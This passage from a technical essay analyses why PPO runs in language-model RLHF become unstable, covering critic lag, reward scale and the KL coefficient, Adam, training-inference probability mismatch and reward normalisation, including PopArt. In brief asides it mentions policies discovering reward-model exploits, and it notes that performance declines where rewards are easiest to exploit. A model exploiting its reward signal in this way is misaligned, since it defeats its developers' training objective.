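A critic that lags behind rising rewards should therefore make responses shorter. When rewards fall, $b$ is negative and the lag should make responses longer. With $\lambda=1$, the error is $b$ at every position, so it adds noise but no bias. With $\lambda=0$, the error falls entirely on the last token and the bias equals $b$. Centring the advantages over the batch subtracts the same amount from every token's advantage, so it can't remove a bias that depends on how many tokens are left.

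Critic lag explains at most part of the collapse that Lin and colleagues saw. The cut-off responses and rising critic loss are consistent with it. But once the reward had dropped, the critic's predictions would have been too high, which should have made the responses longer again, and those runs didn't recover.

A real critic's error also varies from token to token. Huang and colleagues copied their critic from the reward model, whose last five outputs on the response they print are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. If we take these as the new critic's predictions and ignore the KL penalty, the end-of-text token gets an advantage of 0.41, the token before it 2.46, and the one before that 4.44. The largest errors therefore fall on the last words, where the critic's predictions are far too low, rather than on the decision to stop, where they are nearly right.

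### How long the lag lasts

Many PPO implementations clip the critic's updates as well as the policy's. Once a prediction has moved more than a fixed distance from its value at sampling time, moving it further towards the target no longer lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues set this distance to 0.2, so a critic whose predictions are 2 points too low needs about ten batches to correct them, or somewhat fewer if updates for other tokens move them past this limit.

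Gradual improvement is much slower than that. A rise of 6 points over a run of about 1,950 batches averages 0.003 points per batch, or 0.03 if the whole rise happens in the first tenth of the run. If a critic corrects 5% of its error with each batch, it settles 0.06 points behind a steady drift of 0.003 points per batch and 0.6 points behind a drift of 0.03. The 5% is a guess, but the critic would have to learn very slowly for ordinary progress to leave it 2 points behind.

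Sudden changes are more dangerous. A new reward model can move the mean by several points between batches, and a policy that discovers an exploit may produce it in most responses within a few batches. A new task domain can have the same effect when it first appears in training. Later changes in the mix of familiar domains should matter less, because the critic receives the prompt as input and can learn a separate reward level for each kind of task. The schedule of Shen and colleagues, with coding first and general prompts last, would therefore challenge the critic mainly when a new domain is introduced.

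### What Wu and colleagues proved

Wu and colleagues formalise the problem of the shifted mean. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference, $\delta(x)$, depends only on the prompt $x$, because both functions then give the same loss in reward model training. An algorithm is invariant if equivalent rewards lead to identical policy updates on the same prompts and responses. They prove that PPO isn't invariant if the critic starts from the same weights in both cases.

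In the simplest case of the proof, the response is one token long and the advantage is $r - V(x)$. When the reward shifts by $\delta(x)$, the advantage stays the same only if the critic's prediction also shifts by $\delta(x)$, but two identical critics can't predict different values. For longer responses, the proof gives the same geometric decay as above, except that the exponent is one higher, because of either different token indexing or a mistake. Since $\delta(x)$ can be any number, the advantage can be wrong by any amount.

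The paper concludes that this contributes to PPO's instability, but the theorem shows only that the updates differ while the critic is still wrong. It doesn't show that the updates are harmful, or how long the difference lasts once the critic starts to learn.

Their experiments don't close the gap either, because none of them shifts the reward. They compare PPO with the team's own algorithm, P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\delta(x)$ cancels. On the dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time. The comparison looks reasonably fair to PPO, since the team tested five learning rates on PPO and reused the chosen one for P3O. But P3O also has no critic and treats each response as a single action, and either difference could explain why GPT-4 preferred its responses. P3O's policy had also moved further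 from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 9.8 versus 7.0 for PPO.

The paper includes a second invariant algorithm, an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses ranked by the reward model. Its policy reached higher rewards than PPO's but moved further from the reference model. Invariance alone therefore doesn't guarantee a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

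### A change in spread changes the objective

If a program divides only the reward model's score by $\sigma$ and then subtracts the KL penalty, the total reward for a response is

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\sigma} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[r(x,y) - \sigma\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing the scores by $\sigma$ is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, apart from an overall factor of $1/\sigma$. For example, with $\beta=0.05$ and a standard deviation of 2, a run on normalised scores has the same objective, up to that factor, as a run on raw scores with $\beta=0.1$.

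This makes a change in spread different in kind from a change in mean. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use a known formula for the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A constant added to all rewards for a prompt only changes $Z(x)$, so the best policy stays the same and the shift affects only the route that training takes towards it. Doubling the rewards changes the best policy itself. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, then with $\beta=0.05$ the best policy prefers the better one by odds of $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. If the scores differ by 0.2, the odds are $e^4$, or about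 55 to 1.

A large but constant spread is harmless in this respect, because developers can choose $\beta$ to suit it, though they have to do so again for each reward model. At the same $\beta$, the penalty is about 29% weaker relative to the spread for Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model than for their 2.8-billion-parameter one. If every difference between responses' raw scores doubles during a run, the effect is the same as halving $\beta$. Lin and colleagues saw their policy collapse early whenever $\beta$ was below 0.05, so a run that started just above such a threshold could cross it without anyone changing a setting. No one has shown that this happened in a particular run.

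Wu and colleagues trained P3O with KL coefficients from 0.02 to 0.2, equivalent to a tenfold change in reward scale. Larger coefficients gave slightly more reward for a given KL divergence but lowered the final reward. The researchers reported no collapse at any of these settings, which suggests that a wrong effective $\beta$ need not destabilise a run. But P3O lacks the critic that makes PPO sensitive to reward scale in other ways.

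An increase in the reward's scale can destabilise PPO through the critic's loss. If rewards and predictions both become ten times as large, the squared errors become a hundred times as large, while the advantages in the policy's objective grow only tenfold. When the policy and the critic share weights, the critic's gradient then begins to dominate the updates to those weights. When they are separate networks but the program caps their combined gradient norm, a very large critic gradient can still shrink the policy's step. The limit of 0.2 on the critic's movement is in units of reward, so at ten times the scale the critic needs about ten times as many batches to correct the same relative error.

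### What the optimiser absorbs

Most programs don't apply the gradient directly. They use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. With learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$, each step computes

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

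where 0.9 and 0.999 are the usual defaults. If every gradient is ten times as large from the start, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both become ten times as large and the step hardly changes. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ is the only term that prevents exact cancellation. A constant reward scale therefore has little effect on step size, contrary to what the policy's objective alone would suggest.

A sudden change in the gradient has a different effect because $m$ adapts within tens of steps, while $v$ takes thousands. The table shows the size of a step relative to normal, assuming the gradient is constant before the change and constant again after it.

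| Gradient steps after the change | Gradients become 10 times larger | Gradients become 10 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.16 |

Updates are several times too large for a hundred steps or more after a jump, and they stay too small for much longer after a fall. With four gradient steps per batch, 1,000 steps would be 250 batches. A short burst of extreme rewards can therefore cause oversized updates and then slow learning in both the policy and the critic, which also prolongs any lag in the critic.

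Adam also limits the damage from a single jump in the reward. With these defaults, it cannot move a weight by more than about 7.3 times the learning rate in one step, whatever the sequence of gradients, except briefly at the start of training. A thousandfold jump in the reward therefore doesn't cause a much larger step than a tenfold one. Losses or importance ratios can grow without bound only if the first large steps produce a policy or critic whose next updates are also bad.

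However, Adam can't separate signal from noise. In the example with responses A and B, adding 10 to the rewards would leave Adam's steps at roughly their usual size but make their direction almost random.

### Which links have evidence

Researchers have measured mean rewards and found that they differ between reward models and task domains and rise during training. The formulas for the advantage, the KL penalty and Adam show how these shifts can lead to wrong advantages and badly sized steps, under simplifying assumptions such as a critic that is equally wrong everywhere. There is much weaker evidence that these errors then make a run fail. Tajwar and colleagues write that adding a constant to the reward can change the variance of the gradients and thereby make optimisation unstable. They normalise rewards within each batch for this reason, but don't compare the results with those from unnormalised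 rewards. Wu and colleagues also claim more about instability than they tested.

Some runs have also got worse even though their rewards had little room to drift. In the first run of Shen and colleagues, test performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined, although the reward model's scores could only lie between 0 and 1. Performance improved throughout on tasks where a program checked the answer, until about step 2,800 where the reward model had a correct answer for comparison, and until about step 2,100 where it had none. The harder the reward was to exploit, the longer performance improved. Drift could still have contributed, since the rewards that are easiest to exploit may also rise most. The mathematics runs of Yuan and colleagues also failed, with rewards of only 1 or −1.

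A sudden shift of several points could plausibly cause a failure, but slow drift in an otherwise healthy run is unlikely to. A direct test would need fairly little compute. It would use two copies of a stable run and, from some step onwards, add the same constant to every score in both. In the second copy, the constant would also be added to the critic's output. If critic lag matters, responses in the first copy should become shorter for some tens of batches, while the second copy should continue as before. A similar test for the spread would multiply the scores and $\beta$ by the same factor, which preserves the balance between the scores and the KL penalty, so that only the critic and Adam have to adjust.

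## Ruling out causes that normalisation does not remove

A PPO run can fail for reasons unrelated to the scale of the reward, in which case rescaling hides the fault at best. Wrong token probabilities and a badly initialised critic show up in a single batch before training, so they are worth checking first. Testing the step size and the KL coefficient takes extra runs.

### Tokens the policy would not have written

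PPO's formulas assume that the policy sampled the tokens in the batch with the same probabilities that the program later uses in its calculations. *Unstable PPO training*, a Hugging Face forum post, describes a run in which this assumption probably failed. The user was training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards from a network that predicts whether a paragraph answers a question. The program reported an average importance ratio of 2,373,949,488,889,856 for one batch, when the limit was 10, and a KL divergence of −5,529.82. The run then crashed with invalid numbers.

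A large update alone can't explain an average ratio of 2.4 × 10¹⁵. A token's ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its probability at sampling, because no probability exceeds 1. At least one token in the batch must therefore have had a recorded sampling probability below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a sampler that follows the policy would pick a token that rare at most once in about nine billion draws. Either the sampler didn't follow the recorded probabilities, or the program computed some of them wrongly. A badly scaled reward can make an update too large, but it can't explain how such a token got into the batch.

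The negative KL divergence points the same way. True KL divergence can't be negative, but the program only estimates it, by averaging $\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the sampled tokens. If the tokens come from some other distribution $q$, the expected value of this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

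which is negative whenever $q$ is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

A minimum response length can make the KL estimate negative, because it blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99 at some position and the reference model gives it 0.5, and both divide the remainder among the other tokens in the same proportions. With normal sampling, the expected log-ratio at this position is 0.64. With the end-of-text token blocked, every available token has a log-ratio of $\log(0.01/0.5) = -3.9$. Each position where this happens lowers the estimate further.

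Small negative KL estimates can also occur by chance, especially early on, when the policy has barely moved from the reference model, but chance is unlikely to explain a negative value in the thousands. If −5,530 is the total for one response, a KL coefficient of 0.05 turns the penalty into a bonus of about 276 points, which normalising the reward model's score would not remove.

The library's warning listed generation settings as a possible cause. The user had already tried another data type, a minimum output length and an explicit end-of-text token, but none of these worked. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The post doesn't establish the cause, but the minimum length could itself have added a mismatch.

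Some programs log a different KL estimate, $(u-1)-\log u$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is never negative. In the example with the blocked end-of-text token, it would be about 45 per position. With this estimate, a mismatch can appear as a sudden rise in KL, which is easy to misread as a sign that the policy has moved too far.

### When two programs run the same weights

Correct generation settings don't guarantee matching probabilities. Large training systems usually generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. The two programs add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from the policy's own movement with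 two ratios, whose product is

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}.$$

Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the trainer and log only the update ratio. This ratio equals 1 before the first gradient step however much the trainer's probabilities differ from the inference engine's, so a normal-looking ratio doesn't rule out a mismatch. A direct test is to run a fresh batch through the trainer before any update and subtract the inference engine's log-probability from the trainer's for every token. The differences should be close to zero.

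The largest differences matter more than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference, but some individual tokens had differences near 1, so one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens to which the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave about 0.01, while the other tokens in the same response differed by only about 0.001. It reports that even one such token could cause a sequence to collapse. Batches with more of these responses also had larger gradient norms and higher entropy, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

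*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the best evidence that such differences cause failures. It compares vLLM, a widely used inference engine, with VeXact, an engine built for the study that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO that makes one update per batch. The vLLM run got worse after step 280, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run reached 0.753. Batch advantage normalisation, which both runs used, didn't prevent the failure.

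The problem may not show up in KL estimates either. In a GRPO run from the same paper, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, while the estimated KL divergence between the updated and old policies stayed close to that of the healthy run.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list the main sources of mismatch and their fixes:

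| Source | Fix |
|---|---|
| The sampler changes the probabilities before drawing, for example by excluding unlikely tokens (top-p sampling) | Report the probabilities it actually used |
| The trainer converts the text back into tokens and gets a different sequence | Pass the original token numbers to the trainer |
| The sampler still runs on older weights | Update the sampler more often, or limit the delay |
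| Low precision or different low-level code | Use code whose results don't depend on batch size, or train at a finer precision |
| The program filters responses by reward or postpones long ones | Form batches without regard to the outcome |

PPO's clipping is not a reliable substitute for these fixes. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle. When the trainer's and sampler's probabilities matched, the model solved 46.5% of the test problems. When the sampler ran at 8-bit precision, clipped PPO reached 26.2%, while weighting each token by the ratio of trainer to sampler probability, capped at 2, reached 43.2%. When the sampler kept its initial weights throughout, clipped PPO reached 0% and the capped weighting 20.9%. These runs used a rule-based reward and no critic, so the size of the damage in PPO on a learned reward is unclear. The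 test on a fresh batch works in either case.

### Rounding errors and frozen weights

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO with learned reward models on policies of 70 to 410 million parameters. In models below 200 million parameters, they report probability ratios above a million during the first optimisation steps. They attribute these to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only seven binary digits after the leading one. Subtracting two similar log-probabilities in this format loses much of the remaining precision. To remedy this, they used float32 for everything in the PPO loop.

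Rounding is a real problem, but it probably doesn't explain ratios as large as a million. Between −8 and −16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities can change the probability ratio by about 6%. That matters when clipping starts at 20%, but a ratio of a million requires an error of 13.8 in the difference between the log-probabilities. Rounding could produce an error that large if the program first summed the log-probabilities of a long response, since neighbouring values near −3,000 are 16 apart, but the paper describes a per-token calculation.

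Its ablation doesn't isolate the cause. The version that failed in the first mini-batch also had no reference model, and the version that worked also normalised rewards, skipped batches with high ratios and could restore earlier weights. Haque and colleagues define the ratio relative to the reference model, so it would grow as the policy learned, but hardly at all in the first few steps. A cleaner test is to compute the log-probabilities of one batch in both formats with the same weights. If they differ by much more than rounding can explain, something else is wrong as well.

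Larger models may also benefit from finer precision. The remedies for mismatch that Li and colleagues list include two proposals from 2025: training in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, and computing the model's output layer in 32 bits.

Haque and colleagues also found a fault that makes a run look unusually stable. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In some software combinations, the program silently froze those matrices too, so it kept generating responses and computing losses but the policy never changed. A KL divergence that stays at zero is a warning sign, and comparing the trainable weights before and after one update shows whether they are changing.

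### A critic that is wrong from the start

The critic problem that Yuan and colleagues found depends on a token's position in the response. A critic copied from a reward model predicts increasing reward as the response nears its end, and these increases add up in the advantages of earlier tokens. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda=0.95$, this adds about 0.01 to the advantage of a token near the end and about 0.20 to that of a token a hundred tokens earlier.

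Batch advantage normalisation leaves early tokens ahead of late ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this preference for early tokens made the responses shorter.

This can be tested by plotting the critic's average prediction and the average advantage against token position before training. With a good critic and a negligible KL penalty, the average advantage should be close to zero at every position. An excess that grows towards the start suggests bad initialisation. A critic that lags behind a shift in the reward instead makes its largest errors at the end.

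Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic on a frozen policy's returns before PPO begins, and how well it works depends on how long the critic trains. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the mathematics competition problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfits if it trains for longer. Zheng and colleagues also recommend training the critic first, based on their work on a chat policy trained with learned rewards, so the advice isn't limited to long mathematical reasoning.

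Long responses cause a second problem because the final reward's direct weight in the critic's target shrinks with distance from the end of the response, as it does in the advantages. With $\lambda=0.95$, this weight is about 0.006 at 100 tokens from the end and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000. Yuan and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the policy's advantages.

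| Run, with room for about 8,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| Critic trained in advance, no separate $\lambda$ | 29.4% |
| Critic trained in advance, separate $\lambda$ | 41.9% |

The gain from 29.4% to 41.9% may not show that the critic needs a $\lambda$ of 1. The run without separate $\lambda$ values for the policy and the critic has the same scores on three of the four benchmarks as another run in the paper, which set $\lambda$ to 1 for both. If they are the same run, the comparison shows only that the policy does better with a value below 1. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, is not a like-for-like comparison either, because the run that scored 49.0 had twice the context length.

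### Step size and batch size

If the probabilities and the critic look sound, the updates may still be too large or too noisy. Lin and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the number of passes per batch, the batch size and the KL coefficient for their 3-billion-parameter policy. They settled on a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, two passes and batches of 512. Batches of 128 and 2,048 led to unstable training.

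A smaller batch gives noisier gradients. With a quarter as many independent responses, the random error is about twice as large. The failure at 2,048 is harder to explain. If the program splits each batch into mini-batches of a fixed size, a batch four times as large means four times as many gradient steps before new responses are sampled, so the policy can move further from the one that generated the current responses. Lin and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

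Their range of batch sizes doesn't hold for every setup, probably because the safe size depends on the other settings. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses per batch and still kept their final recipe stable for 10,000 steps, but they used half the learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, and several other stabilising measures.

The simplest test is to restart from a checkpoint well before the failure with half the learning rate, and separately with one pass per batch. If a restarted run stays healthy well beyond the KL divergence at which the original failed, large steps were probably the cause. If it takes longer to fail but does so at about the same KL divergence, the policy is probably moving in the same bad direction more slowly.

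### How much KL penalty a run needs

Lin and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty led to a higher final reward for KL coefficients between 0.05 and 0.3. Below 0.05, early collapses produced a worse model than at 0.05. They don't report how many runs failed at each setting.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing restraints on the policy. Training converged at first with all of them, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept it stable for long. Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference. Normalising and clipping the reward helped for a while, but the trends that preceded collapse in plain PPO continued. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, by contrast, KL divergence came back down later in training.

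An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread over many tokens, and it needs no reference model. Zheng and colleagues had to limit the size of the bonus, and training collapsed when they changed that limit by 10%. Even with the right setting, they saw no clear advantage over the KL penalty, which they recommend instead.

Anthropic's experience seems to contradict this. According to Zheng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2022 that it had trained a helpful and harmless assistant with a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. This isn't surprising, because at that setting the policy loses one point of reward for every 1,000 units of summed log-ratio, compared with every 20 units at 0.05. But it also implies that Anthropic could train with almost no penalty. Its models, reward models and run lengths differed from those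 of the other two teams, and any of these could be the reason. Yuan and colleagues also trained successfully with a coefficient of 0, but with a rule-based reward.

A value of 0.05 is therefore a reasonable starting point but not a universal threshold, partly because its effect depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reward. If normalisation appears to stabilise a run with $\sigma$ above 1, the run is worth repeating with raw scores and the equivalent coefficient, $\sigma\beta$. If the repeat is equally stable, the improvement probably came from the stronger KL penalty.

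## Normalising the reward

Methods of normalising the reward differ mainly in which scores they use to estimate the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and in how much these estimates change during a run. Fixed estimates stop matching the policy's scores as it improves. Updating the estimates can correct this, but it keeps changing the scale of the values the critic has to predict.

### From fixed to moving statistics

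The smallest intervention is to centre the scores once. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the reference summaries have a mean of 0, leaving the spread unchanged. Another option is to estimate both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ on a calibration set, such as the reward model's preference data, and keep them fixed for the whole run. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* describes this as the usual practice for keeping PPO stable.

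Running statistics are computed from the scores of responses that the policy generates during training. A cumulative average gives equal weight to every score since the start of the run, so it responds more slowly to new scores as training continues. An exponential moving average gives recent scores more weight, and the influence of old ones gradually fades. Per-batch whitening uses only the current batch's scores.

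Suppose the average score rises steadily from 0 to 6 over 1,950 batches, while the standard deviation within each batch stays at 2. The table shows what each method does at the end of that run. The exponential average gives each new batch a weight of 1%.

| Method | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Normalised score of a response that scores 6 | Normalised score of a response that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
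| Centring once | 0 | not used | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed mean and deviation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cumulative statistics | 3 | 2.65 | 1.13 | −1.13 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.70 | 2.02 | 0.15 | −2.81 |
| Whitening each batch | 6 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

At the start of the run, a response with a score of 0 is average, and every method maps its score to about 0. By the end, the exponential average maps the same score to −2.81, although the reward model still gives the response a 0. The cumulative $\sigma$ is larger than the spread within any batch because it also includes the rise in the average over the run, so it shrinks the differences between current responses by about a quarter compared with whitening.

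### Updating the running statistics

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, cover both running versions with one rule. They developed it for agents that play Atari games, where rewards differ enormously in size from one game to another. With $\bar r_k$ for the average score in batch $k$ and $\overline{r^2}_k$ for the average squared score, the rule is

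$$\mu_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,\mu_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\bar r_k, \qquad \nu_k = (1-\alpha_k)\,\nu_{k-1} + \alpha_k\,\overline{r^2}_k, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \nu_k - \mu_k^2.$$

Setting $\alpha_k = 1/k$ gives the cumulative version, and a constant $\alpha$ gives the exponential one. In code, the cumulative version can also merge the variances directly, which avoids subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers:

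```
count, mean, var = 0, 0, 0
for each batch of N scores r:
    m = average(r)
    v = average((r - m)^2)
    total = count + N
    d = m - mean
    var  = (count*var + N*v + d^2 * count*N/total) / total
    mean = mean + d * N/total
    count = total
    r_norm = (r - mean) / max(sqrt(var), floor)
```

The exponential version needs a step size `alpha` and, preferably, a limit `c` on the normalised score:

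```
mean, sq, k = 0, 0, 0
for each batch of scores r:
    k = k + 1
    a = max(alpha, 1/k)              # plain average at first
    mean = (1 - a)*mean + a*average(r)
    sq   = (1 - a)*sq   + a*average(r^2)
    sd   = sqrt(max(sq - mean^2, 0))
    r_norm = clip((r - mean) / max(sd, floor), -c, c)
```

With a step size of $\alpha=0.1$, the weight of an old batch halves about every 7 batches, and with $\alpha=0.01$ about every 69. A value taken from other code needs converting if that code updates its statistics at a different interval. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used $3\times10^{-4}$ for game-playing agents, with one update per rollout (one stretch of play). If we treat a response as a rollout, a batch of 512 responses would give a combined step of about 0.14. Using $3\times10^{-4}$ once per batch would instead give a half-life of about 2,300 batches, longer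 than the whole run of Huang and colleagues.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) tried van Hasselt and colleagues' method on Atari and got significantly worse results than with its own method. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that the agent may have made destructive updates before the moving statistics had adapted, because its training batches contained highly rewarding states from the start. A language-model run can avoid this problem by warming up the statistics on a few thousand scored responses from the initial policy before the first update, which takes little compute. The `1/k` term in the pseudocode also helps, because it makes the first batch set the statistics on its own.

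Updating the statistics before normalising gives some protection against outliers, because an extreme score enlarges $\sigma$ before the division. van Hasselt and colleagues prove that updating with each target individually keeps the normalised value within $\pm\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, or about ±100 for $\alpha=10^{-4}$. The limit is looser with batches, because each of the $N$ responses has a weight of only $\alpha/N$. It becomes $\pm\sqrt{N/\alpha-1}$, or ±226 for $N=512$ and $\alpha=0.01$. Because these limits are so wide, it is still useful to clip the normalised reward to a range such as ±5. This would rarely affect ordinary text, since the highest validation scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models were about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

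Much tighter clipping changes what the policy learns. Earlier Atari agents clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counted the same as any other positive reward. van Hasselt and colleagues point out that agents trained this way maximise how often they get a reward instead of how much they get.

Subtracting the mean moves the reward's zero point, so any fixed number in the reward needs adjusting to match. If a program normalises the scores but still gives −1 to responses without an end-of-text token, about 16% of ordinary responses would score lower than that, assuming a normal distribution. The penalty would have to be nearer −5 to be lower than almost any ordinary score.

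If the program normalises the score before subtracting the KL penalty, changes in the standard deviation $\sigma$ alter the effective KL coefficient $\beta$ during the run. Dividing by $\sigma$ after the subtraction avoids this, but it creates a problem with response length if the program computes the statistics over individual token rewards. This problem may have affected the whitening experiment of Huang and colleagues.

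### How a moving normaliser affects the critic and the objective

A moving mean can shorten the disturbance after a jump in the reward. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their average suddenly rises by 4 points, a critic that can move by only 0.2 per batch needs 20 batches to catch up. With an exponential average and $\alpha=0.1$, the normalised average is 2.3 in the first batch after the jump and falls to about 1.1 by the fifth. The critic reaches its target after about 5 batches and then has to follow it back towards 0.

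Meanwhile, $\sigma$ rises because the statistics mix scores from before and after the jump. It peaks six or seven batches later, at about 2.2. If the program normalises before subtracting the KL penalty, the penalty temporarily has more than twice its usual weight relative to the score. This probably makes the jump safer, but it also slows learning.

Subtracting the overall mean reward can shift the critic's targets in the wrong direction when some prompts improve and others don't. Suppose half the prompts are chat prompts, whose average score rises from 1 to 5, and half are coding prompts, whose average stays at 1. The overall mean rises from 1 to 3. If the program subtracts it, the critic's target for chat rises by 2 points instead of 4, but its target for coding falls by 2 points instead of staying the same. Subtracting a separate mean for each domain would prevent this.

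A shrinking spread seems more dangerous. If the policy settles on one template and $\sigma$ falls from 2 to 0.2, a difference of 0.1 between two scores grows from 0.05 to 0.5 after normalisation. The effective KL coefficient falls to a tenth, when the remaining differences between responses may be mostly noise in the reward model. The code therefore needs a lower bound on $\sigma$ that is not far below its initial value, perhaps half of it. The bounds in published game-playing code, 0.0001 in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* and 0.001 in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), only prevent numerical problems.

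Normalised scores are also useless for monitoring progress, so logs should include the raw scores. In the table's example, the exponential average keeps the mean normalised score near 0 while the raw score climbs by 6 points.

### Rescaling the critic with PopArt

van Hasselt and colleagues' method, PopArt, removes the critic's part of this cost. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The critic's last layer computes a normalised prediction $g = w\cdot h + b$ from the features $h$ of the layers below. The prediction in raw units is $f = \sigma g + \mu$. Whenever the statistics change to $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$, PopArt also changes the last layer:

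$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

Substituting these into $\sigma_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{new}}\cdot h + b_{\text{new}}) + \mu_{\text{new}}$ gives $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)+\mu$, so the raw prediction is unchanged for every input. For example, with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, a normalised prediction of 0.5 means a return of 2. If the statistics change to $\mu_{\text{new}}=3$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}=4$ and the last layer stays the same, 0.5 means a return of 5. PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the normalised prediction becomes −0.25, which still means a return of $4\times(-0.25)+3=2$.

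In its original form, PopArt normalises only the critic's training targets. If the program computes advantages from raw rewards and raw predictions, the normaliser doesn't change the policy's objective or the weight of the KL penalty. Normalising the score itself differs mainly in that the policy also learns from a score whose scale changes during training.

A program that does normalise the score can use the same two formulas to update its critic. In the chat and coding example, they would lower the critic's predictions for coding prompts by exactly 2 as the mean rose by 2. The correction is only approximate, however, if the program normalises the score before subtracting KL penalties. The critic then predicts the normalised score minus future penalties, and those penalties don't shrink when $\sigma$ grows. If the expected penalties are 0.5 and $\sigma$ doubles, PopArt would wrongly reduce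 them to 0.25. The correction for the mean also requires a discount factor of 1, because otherwise the subtracted mean counts for less at earlier tokens.

The evidence for PopArt comes from games and is mixed. van Hasselt and colleagues report that it could replace reward clipping on Atari without reducing overall performance, whereas *Observe and Look Further* found it worse than its own method. One argument for PopArt is that, with plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the critic's lower layers. But *Return-based Scaling* observes that Adam seems to neutralise many of these differences in scale. Its agents trained with plain gradient descent hardly beat random play, so they couldn't show what normalisation adds without Adam. Developers usually train language models with a variant of Adam, so the best reason to use PopArt there is probably that it keeps the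 critic's predictions consistent when the normalisation statistics change.

### Fixed normalisation of Icelandic legal summaries

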